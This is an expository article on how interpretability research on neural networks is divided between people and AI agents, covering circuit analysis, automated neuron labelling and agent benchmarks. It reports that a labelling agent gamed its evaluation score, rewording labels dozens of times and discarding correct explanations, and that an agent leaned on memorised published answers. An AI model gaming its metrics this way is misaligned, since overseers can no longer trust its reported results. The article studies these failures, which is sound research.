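# Dividing interpretability research between people and AI agents

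## What an interpretability study consists of, and what trusting one requires

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Engineers design a network's training, but they do not write the procedures it ends up following, and they almost never know what those procedures are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, likens the work to reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, guess what each part does, and test the guesses. This has always taken a great deal of manual effort, and since 2023 researchers have passed a growing share of it to AI models. The network under study is called the target model, to distinguish it from the AI that studies it.

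A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. A neuron is a single unit in the model, and its activation is the number it produces for a given piece of text. Early researchers studied neurons one at a time, which proved difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons, that seems to represent one concept.

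The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It splits them into a very large number of candidate features, few of them active at once, and rebuilds the original activations from those few. The rebuilt activations lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million candidate features into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

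A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. To find its members, researchers intervene on the running model. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", and move one component's output from one run into the other. If moving a component's output from the Italian run into the French one changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information about the country. The experiment doesn't show which components carry information common to both prompts, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In steering, a cruder intervention, researchers add or strengthen a feature's direction while the model runs and watch how the model's output changes.

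### One sentence in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. They picked this task because it involves real grammar and a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far (John, Mary, John), strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They claimed that the model does something like this.

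GPT-2 small is good at the task. On 100,000 sentences that the team generated from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The team's main measure was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to each possible next token, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong one's. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

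The model has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence that has three unrelated names, which removes the clue that one name repeats. They let the replacement act only along a chosen route through the network, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They named this refinement of activation patching path patching. Three heads in the late layers pushed the output strongly towards the right name, and two pushed against it.

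Those three heads attended mostly to "Mary". The team guessed that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, and then tested the copying separately, on names in general. For each of the three, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Before this test, the label "Name Mover Heads" had little support.

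To find out why the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John, the researchers did another round of path patching. It led them to four earlier heads, and patching these shifted the Name Movers' attention back to John. They also found even earlier heads that detect a repeated name, and they tested this detection in two of them on strings of random tokens.

They then tried to disprove their own explanation by knocking out all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had done little copying before took over. Removing heads one at a time would not have revealed these backups. The team added eight of them to the circuit as "Backup Name Mover Heads".

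The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To see how well it accounts for the behaviour, the team kept those heads and replaced the output of every other head with an average taken over the three-name sentences. The logit difference of the whole model, *F*(*M*), and that of the circuit alone, *F*(*C*), differed by 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. A harder test is whether the circuit and the model still agree when the same components are removed from both. For any set *K* of the circuit's components, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. It was small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up *K* step by step to maximise the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the explanation was still missing something in the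 model.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of their hypothesis, that repeating both names should confuse the model if it depends on spotting the repeated name. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concluded that their work was evidence that large models can be understood mechanistically. They also listed what they did not understand, including the role of the layers between the attention layers, and named checks they had skipped for lack of time.

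The account has held up in part. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) re-examined it using SAE features, agreed with it closely, and found finer differences that depend on which name comes first. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-examined sentences that repeat both names. The three-step procedure rules out both names in these sentences and leaves no answer, but the model still favoured the right name about 89% of the time, by their estimate.

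The circuit on its own even outperformed the model it was meant to explain, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12, and 3.17 against 1.23 when Mary appeared three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which knocked out everything outside the circuit. That cut the route from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats, so those heads could pick up only the repeated "John", which is the right name to suppress. When the researchers searched for circuits again using the new sentences, they found all the old heads with some added connections. The list of heads therefore held up, but the description of what they do together needed amending. The problem was already visible in the 2022 results. The 23% failure rate fits the hypothesis, but the procedure does not explain how the model gets the other 77% right.

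### Six kinds of work

The study mixes several jobs that a single team happened to do together:

- Choosing the question: deciding which model and which behaviour to study, and which sentences count as instances of it.
- Labelling: describing in a few words what one component responds to or does, as in "Name Mover Head".
- Running experiments: carrying out the patching, knockouts and measurements.
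- Proposing hypotheses: stating something testable about a component or mechanism, such as the three-step procedure.
- Searching for counterexamples: looking for inputs or interventions on which a hypothesis fails, as the greedy search and the sentences with two repeated names did.
- Drawing conclusions: deciding what all the results together entitle anyone to believe, about the circuit or about the model as a whole.

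These jobs overlap. A label is a hypothesis about one component, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated such descriptions as conclusions before testing them. They also point out that published papers rarely show the repeated guessing and testing, only the final description. But the jobs differ in scale. There may be millions of components to label separately, while the 2022 study had one question and one main hypothesis.

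The main reason to delegate is scale. Five researchers produced an incomplete account of one sentence pattern in a model with 144 attention heads. Labelling the 16 million candidate features in the GPT-4 autoencoder, at a minute each, would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 133 years. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* says that explaining every computation in models of GPT-4's size "will almost certainly require more automation". There are also few people to do the work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) calls human expertise the bottleneck, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes human AI safety researchers as slow and scarce compared with the AI systems that might help them. The question, then, is which of the six jobs people can hand to AI models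 with little loss of trust in the results.

### Grounds for trusting work one did not do

Carlsmith separates two ways to judge a piece of work. A reader of a string theory textbook can work through its claims, or can ask about the professors who wrote it and the review it went through. The second way covers two kinds of evidence, and it helps to separate them for delegated research, which gives three grounds for trust. People can easily check the result without redoing the work, inspect the steps that led to it, or rely on the worker's record on problems with known answers.

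Large computations threaten inspection first, and philosophers of science discussed this difficulty before language models raised it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask why scientists may believe a computer simulation when no human could follow all its steps. They answer that the simulation must be a reliable process, and that evidence of its reliability can come from outside it: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. On this view, scientists can be justified in trusting a simulation whose steps they cannot inspect if the other evidence is strong. The argument applies less well to AI agents that do research, because a given simulation program has a fairly stable task, whereas Haklay and colleagues note that the explanations of automated interpretability systems can vary substantially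 from run to run.

Counterexamples are the easiest results to check. The 26 heads of the 2022 circuit have some 67 million subsets, so it is hard to find one that shows the circuit is incomplete, but confirming it takes two measurements, regardless of who found it or how. Accepting that a search found no counterexample requires trusting whoever ran the search. Random sampling suggested that the circuit was complete, and the greedy search then showed that it was not.

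In principle, people can check an experiment by reading its code and running it again. AI agents can already do much of the experimental work. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, with only logistical help from people. But *Research with AI Agents* (2026) warns that in complex systems the record of an agent's reasoning and tool calls is too long for people to review. Readable code also does not show whether the experiment was the right one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that tasks which look clear-cut contain many judgement calls about details. The 2022 knockout procedure was one such call, and its side effect on sentences with two repeated names came to light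 two years later.

Researchers can partly check a label by testing whether it lets someone predict how strongly the component responds to new text. Finding the label sensible is a poor substitute for this test. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers can often find plausible explanations even for directions picked arbitrarily. Testing a labeller against known answers is harder, since nobody has the true description of a real neuron. Researchers therefore build artificial components. MIT CSAIL made a test set of functions that imitate network components and come with correct descriptions, so anyone can score an automatic labeller on them. But a labeller that does well on artificial components may not do as well on real ones.

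People don't need to trust whoever proposed a hypothesis if the tests of it are severe enough. But they cannot test a hypothesis that nobody proposed, so they also need to know whether an AI overlooks mechanisms. They can check whether it rediscovers mechanisms that humans have already described. The indirect-object circuit is an obvious choice, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it as a test bed. However, the circuit is so well known that an AI may not need to rediscover it. Haklay and colleagues found that the model behind their agent could recite the circuit from memory, including its heads and their functions.

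The three help least with choosing the question and drawing conclusions. People can read the reasons for choosing a question, which are usually short, but they have no answer key to check the choice against. *Research with AI Agents* treats a question's importance as a matter of expert judgement that formal criteria cannot fully capture. The choice also affects every later step. Sharkey and colleagues call picking tasks that are simple to study "streetlight interpretability", and say it gives a misleading impression of how hard the method would be to apply to an arbitrary task.

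Conclusions are harder still. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. One of their main examples is weighing pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions. In the 2022 study, for instance, the tests of the finished circuit all relied on the same kind of knockout, so a flaw in the knockout could affect all of them. In the 2026 case studies, the agents' engineering held up, but one of the human experts faulted the work for generalising too far from limited experiments.

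Careful checking matters more when a study's conclusion concerns a model's goals, because nobody can safely test that conclusion by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to reason from indirect evidence, and a person has to judge whether the reasoning holds. That person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

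## Language models that label neurons and features

In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model that Wang and colleagues had studied by hand. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, far too many for a team of people to examine. The researchers also had GPT-4 test the descriptions.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The method has three steps. To explain a neuron, a language model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a label that fits the pattern. To simulate the neuron, a model given only the label and a passage guesses how strongly the neuron fires on each token. To score the label, a program computes the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. The correlation is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect proportion and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

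Take an invented neuron and the sentence "The ferry left the harbour", with three candidate labels:

| | The | ferry | left | the | harbour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | |
| Guesses from "boats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Guesses from "boats and the places they dock" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Guesses from "verbs" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

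The real activations average 3, so they differ from their average by −3, 5, −2, −3 and 3. The guesses from "boats" average 2 and differ from it by −2, 8, −2, −2 and −2. Multiplying the two rows of differences token by token gives 6, 40, 4, 6 and −6, which add up to 50. The squared differences add up to 56 for the real activations and 80 for the guesses, so the score is 50 / √(56 × 80), or 0.75. The label "boats" misses the harbour but still scores fairly well, because the ferry contributes 40 of the 50. The score also doesn't depend on overall scale, so doubling every guess would leave it unchanged.

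Only about 1.7% of the real neurons, some 5,200 of 307,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure, according to its founder, Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Anthropic's researchers got a similar result with a small one-layer model in the same year as the project. They rated its neurons on a rubric with a maximum score of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

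A low score can mean that the neuron responds to many unrelated things, that the explainer wrote a poor label, or that the simulator applied a good label badly. The score alone doesn't distinguish these. Much of the field attributed low scores to the neurons themselves and moved on to SAE features, but kept the labelling method. Anthropic, for example, used automatic labels in its 2024 study of features in one of its own models.

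### Cheaper tests, and what they leave out

Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to make a guess for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less compute and use yes-or-no questions. In detection, a judge model reads the label and a set of passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Delphi, an open-source labelling library from the research group EleutherAI, uses both tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used fuzzing as its main measure because fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores.

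Detection does not check whether the label picks out the right word. For the invented neuron above, the label "shipping" would probably pass, though it does not explain why "ferry" matters and "left" does not. Fuzzing would catch some of these errors. The results of both tests depend on which passages the judge gets. If the activating passages all come from the neuron's strongest responses, the tests do not check whether the label fits the weaker ones. If the non-activating passages are random text, a vague label is enough to tell the two groups apart.

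Neither test measures what the component does to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label written from the text that activates this neuron does not mention John. Anyone reading only the activating passages would see software security and the New Testament, and might well conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated ideas.

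Researchers have to intervene to find such effects, either by steering or by switching the component off and seeing what the model loses. Steering shows what a feature can cause when forced on, but not which text normally turns it on. The result also depends on how strongly they steer, since steering too strongly makes the model produce gibberish.

### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's labels in a project for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme in AI safety research. They compared Delphi's labels with explanations written by a person for the first 50 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two short sentences, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the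 50 labels (38%) failed.

Seven of the 19 labels lacked sensitivity, meaning they were broader or narrower than what the feature responds to. Delphi's explainer mostly sees the examples that activate a feature most strongly, and these often look much more uniform than the rest. Another seven described the input text, but the features were better explained by the next token they predict. Two were wrong. One was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u", a pattern that is hard for language models to detect because they do not process text letter by letter. The last three were accurate but close to unreadable. One used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, while the human version used 14.

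Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. It could sample weaker activations, write sentences that ought to activate the feature and sentences that ought not to, look for inputs that would break its own hypothesis, steer the model, and score its draft labels along the way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the labels and also served as the judge. Human interpretability researchers labelled features too, with the same kinds of tools. On the 27 features that all three methods covered, the average scores in per cent were:

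| | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85.1 | 80.9 | 58.0 |
| Fuzzing | 78.8 | 76.5 | 58.9 |
| Embedding | 87.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |
| Average | 83.8 | 81.6 | 67.6 |
| Features won (number) | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The agent did no better than Delphi, and the experts did far worse than either, except on the embedding score, which compares texts by numerical representations of their meaning. (The summary at the top of the write-up gives the experts 58%, but that is their detection score alone. Their average was 67.6%.)

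Parkhamchuk and Payne offer this as weak evidence that the features are the limit, since many have no clean one-sentence explanation. That may be true of some features, but their examples point more strongly to a problem with the test. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Both labels describe the same feature, so its messiness cannot explain the gap. A short rule is easier for a judge model to apply than a qualified one, even when the qualifications are true. For a feature that anticipates words about applications, the human label described the effect on the output and scored 55%, while Delphi's described the input and scored 85.5%. The sample is small, and Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria by which the experts' labels are better,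 but the test fairly clearly underrates those labels.

The test also affected what the agent did. The agent seldom used its steering tool, which could have exposed the features Delphi misdescribes, because steering results don't improve detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature it ran five rounds of experiments and then reworded its label 45 times, seeking a two per cent improvement, without investigating further. In several runs it reached a correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest scorer beat both Delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried tended towards gaming the score.

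The agent sometimes found the real pattern in features where Delphi had failed, such as a feature for television-related nouns that Delphi had attributed to the word "on". Its labels were also usually shorter and easier to read. But each label cost between $0.39 and $1.70. At those prices, labelling the 16 million candidate features in OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder would cost between $6 million and $27 million.

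Other papers report that refinement does help. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents form hypotheses about a feature, test them on new sequences and revise their explanation based on the activations. On SAE features that are hard to interpret, their explanations had 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than those from existing automatic methods. The agents also explained some features that the researchers had found opaque, including one that fires on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. Gains have also been reported for NeuronScope, which refines its descriptions over several rounds.

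The SPAR results do not support the idea that agents help on hard features and add little on easy ones, which would have reconciled these findings. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted their features by how far the activations concentrate on a single token. The agent beat Delphi on the most concentrated group, 91.6% to 89.5%, and did worse on the most diffuse, 74.2% to 76.2%. With five features in each group, these differences could easily be noise, and the diffuse features are not necessarily the difficult ones. The disagreement matters for how much of a network people can hope to understand. If the *Multi-shot AutoInterp* result holds up, many features that seem uninterpretable only need more patient study, but if Parkhamchuk and Payne are right about the features, more study will not help. Either way, an agent can get better at predicting activations without getting better at explaining what a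 feature is for.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether good scores show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. For each model, they made scrambled copies by replacing the trained parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They also used the models as they were before training. Neither the scrambled nor the untrained models can do anything useful with language. The researchers trained SAEs on all the models, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama-3.1-70B write the labels and judge them by fuzzing.

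In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were much alike, and for Pythia-6.9b the curves overlapped across layers. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which every occurrence of a word entered the trained model as a fresh set of random numbers. The judge did little better than chance on this control, so the test can produce low scores.

The control suggests why the random networks scored so well. In an ordinary network, trained or not, a given word always enters as the same list of numbers. Heap and colleagues speculate that random layers largely preserve the structure already in the text, where most words are rare, so an SAE can still find a direction that activates on "ferry" and almost nothing else. A label that names the word then predicts the feature's activations very well. Their measurements fit this account. Features from random networks tended to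 fire on one token or a handful at every depth, while in trained networks, features from later layers fired on more tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract.

The labels of the random networks' features may well be true. The "ferry" feature, for example, does fire on that word. But a high score establishes only that a label predicts when a component is active, not that training put the concept there or that the model uses it for anything. Average scores are therefore limited evidence in research that hands labelling to AI. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring a randomised copy of the network for comparison, along with measuring how abstract the features are. The comparison is easy to run, and readers can easily notice when it is missing. Random networks did score lower than trained ones in the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.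 Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models.

### Goodfire's neuron audit

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He calls the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that a single main job accounts for roughly 90% of the poles, though many of these also do minor related things. About 7% combine two jobs that are related to each other, and he has no explanation for the last 2 to 4%.

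Cammarata argues that the seemingly unrelated things a neuron responds to often share a theme. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that fires for both cat faces and car fronts. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, describes his new interpretation of this neuron as a detector of pointed shapes. The neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He thinks that neurons start detecting related things during training, as when a language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

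An automatic tool did at least part of the judging behind the 90% figure, and Cammarata checked smaller sets more closely himself. The tool made a mistake much like Delphi's. It listed unrelated jobs for a neuron associated with the Titanic because it considered only the preceding text and missed that in many of those passages the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. Counting strong activations in the sets he checked, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though he cautions that the samples were relatively small. His closer reading helps catch the tool's errors, but he is proposing the hypothesis and works at a company with a commercial interest in interpretable networks.

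The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 describe different models and measure different things. GPT-2 XL allows a closer comparison. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. The model did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise must come partly from better tools and partly from a different standard. A neuron can have one main theme even if no short label predicts its activations well. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and that the single score is only a rough guide.

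IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of unrelated concepts. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also inflates the total, because a neuron with unrelated roles on its two sides counts as two clean poles. A theme found after looking at the examples is weak evidence, because people easily find plausible explanations for arbitrary directions.

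Predicting new activations is a better test. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper in November, tried this on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents experimented on neurons and wrote the descriptions. A judge model then used a description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test because the comparison is with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The result is better evidence for a label than a correlation, because it shows that the description captures something the model relies on. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge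 that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things.

Work outside Goodfire supports parts of the case. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than Cammarata's finding, because a neuron could still add different things on different occasions.

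Model size remains a problem for explanations built from neuron labels. Tigges and colleagues had reported that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of their model's neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest has about twenty times as many neurons, so explaining one of its predictions would mean consulting far more labels.

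Nanda also doubts that good labels for single neurons can give a complete picture of a model. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Someone could label both neurons accurately and still miss the plan.

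## AI agents that design and run their own experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that chooses and runs its own experiments on a target model. Unlike a labeller such as Delphi, which works from passages that a program has selected, an agent decides what evidence to collect. MIT researchers built some of the early ones, including one that came with FIND, their 2023 test set of artificial functions with known descriptions. That agent could call a function on any input, look at the output, and use it to choose the next input. MIT CSAIL reported that the agent did better than existing automatic methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately.

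MAIA followed in 2024 and applied the same loop to real vision models. If a neuron responded strongly to photographs of men in suits, MAIA could collect the images that activated it most, guess that it detects ties, edit the tie out of one picture, and check whether the activation fell. It could then revise the guess and try again. Its builders warned that people had to supervise it. MAIA was prone to confirmation bias, sometimes declaring its first hypothesis correct when the evidence did not support it, and it sometimes reached a conclusion after looking at too few images.

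### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, to work out what each component in a circuit does, which is the slowest part of a study like the one on indirect objects. They told the agent in advance which components were in the circuit. For each component, the agent received 20 prompts from the task and had to write a short description of the component's function.

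The agent had four tools. The first showed which earlier tokens an attention head reads from (its attention pattern). The second, the logit lens, converted a component's output into next-token probabilities, which roughly indicate the word that the component makes more likely. The third ran activation patching between any two prompts, including ones the agent had written. The fourth listed a prompt's tokens with their positions, so that the agent could aim the other tools at the right token.

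In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposed experiments to decide between them, giving a reason for each. A separate program ran the experiments and returned the results. The instructions required patching, because an attention pattern alone does not show that a head causes anything. The agent stopped when it judged it had established one hypothesis, which took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, without running more experiments.

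In one run, the agent studied an attention head that Wang and colleagues had labelled a Name Mover. To test whether the head responded only to sentences about giving, the agent wrote others, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also reversed the order of the names and tried sentences with three people. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name.

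The agent's explanation is close to the one Wang and colleagues published, but it depends on who is acting rather than on which name occurs twice. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is both the actor and the repeated name. The same is true of nearly all the test sentences that Haklay and colleagues print, so those sentences cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its experiments had tested.

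To score the agent, the researchers collected six circuits that people had already analysed:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 other layers | 2 |
| Acronyms: completing "CEO" from the full title | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
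| Coloured objects: naming the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking: saying what is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

(The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 18 heads here instead of 26 because the list leaves out the eight backup heads.)

They used three measures of accuracy, with GPT-5 as the judge for two of them:

- Component functionality accuracy: the judge reads the agent's description of one component and picks the published description that fits it best. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right one.
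- Cluster functionality accuracy: the judge does the same with the agent's description of a whole group. Each group scores the share of its members that belong to the published group the judge picked, and the researchers average over groups.
- Component assignment accuracy: no judge is involved. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published groups in whatever way gives the most matches, and counts the share of components that match.

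Suppose the agent groups three heads and describes them as copying the name, and two of the three are Name Movers in the published account. If the judge matches the description to the Name Movers, the group scores two thirds for cluster functionality.

For comparison, Claude also described the components in a single pass, without running its own experiments. It worked from the results of a fixed batch of experiments on ten prompts, including patching with randomly chosen counterparts. The agent did about as well as this baseline. Both came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither consistently matched them.

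The scoring may hide some of the difference. The judge chooses from a short list, so it can still match a vague description to the right entry, and for the greater-than circuit a random choice would be right half the time. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of sentences, which the single pass could not do, but Haklay and colleagues point out that their scores could not capture this. Some disagreements also came from errors in the published answers, such as a head labelled "previous-token" that more often attends elsewhere. Still, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also failed to beat a fixed procedure, and neither result gives much reason to assume that letting an agent choose its experiments produces better answers.

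### Memory and scrambled evidence

Claude reproduced the published GPT-2 circuit from memory almost correctly, adding two wrong heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced it, with more mistakes. This memorisation was easy to miss in the agent's ordinary work because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and its answers fell short of the published ones. Most of its explanations also avoided the published terms, though the single-pass system once used "name mover".

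Claude said it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it guessed a procedure broadly like the published one from a single example prompt. Researchers have documented only a few behaviours of this kind in detail, and most are simple enough that a well-informed guess about the mechanism is often close.

Haklay and colleagues then tried to find out how much the agent relied on its experiments. They kept the GPT-2 indirect-object task and corrupted the results that the tools returned:

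reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The agent receives a mix of the true result and a scrambled one, which contains the same numbers in random order. The scrambled share of the mix, α, ranges from 0 to 1. The experiment included three runs at each of seven values of α. Accuracy changed little until α exceeded 0.7, then fell steeply for both the agent and the single pass.

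The steady scores below 70% may mean that Claude was falling back on memory, or that enough signal was left. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the correct name. At α = 0.7, the agent sees 0.27 on that name and 0.63 on some other word. This is misleading for one prompt, but if the scrambling picks a different word each time, only the correct name keeps turning up over ten prompts, so a careful reader could still find it.

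The steep fall in score is more informative, because a system that only recited the paper would have kept its score when the results were pure noise. But it does not show that the agent could have discovered the circuit. Claude may have already known that the circuit contains Name Movers and used the attention pattern only to recognise one, which is much easier than coming up with the category. The researchers tested one circuit, and conclude only that memory cannot fully explain the results.

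### Swapping one head for another

Comparing agents with published work always carries these risks, so Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need a published answer. Replacing one head's weights with another's should hardly change the model's predictions if the two heads do the same job, but should shift them if the heads do different jobs.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads from, called KQ, and another that determines what information it passes on, called OV. The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The distance between the heads is the average over the two swaps:

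dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ(*h*₁, *h*₂) + √JSD_OV(*h*₁, *h*₂))

They computed this on 40 examples for every pair of heads in a circuit. They then used a standard statistic, the silhouette score, to check whether a given grouping puts similar heads together. For one head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), and the grouping's score is the average over heads. A head that is 0.2 away from its own group and 0.3 away from the next scores 0.33, while a head in the wrong group, with those distances swapped, scores −0.33.

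The agent and the single pass each produced 15 groupings per circuit:

| Circuit | Random | Expert | Agent, average | Agent, best | Single pass, average | Single pass, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
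| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

(The greater-than circuit is missing, presumably because all its heads belong to one published group and there is no other group to compare them with.)

The experts' groupings beat random ones in every case, which is some evidence that the measure reflects something real. The agent and the single pass usually averaged close to zero, and the differences between them are small compared with the variation from run to run. Both had their lowest average scores on entity tracking, the largest circuit and the one in the largest model. On the acronym circuit, the best machine groupings scored nearly twice as high as the published grouping.

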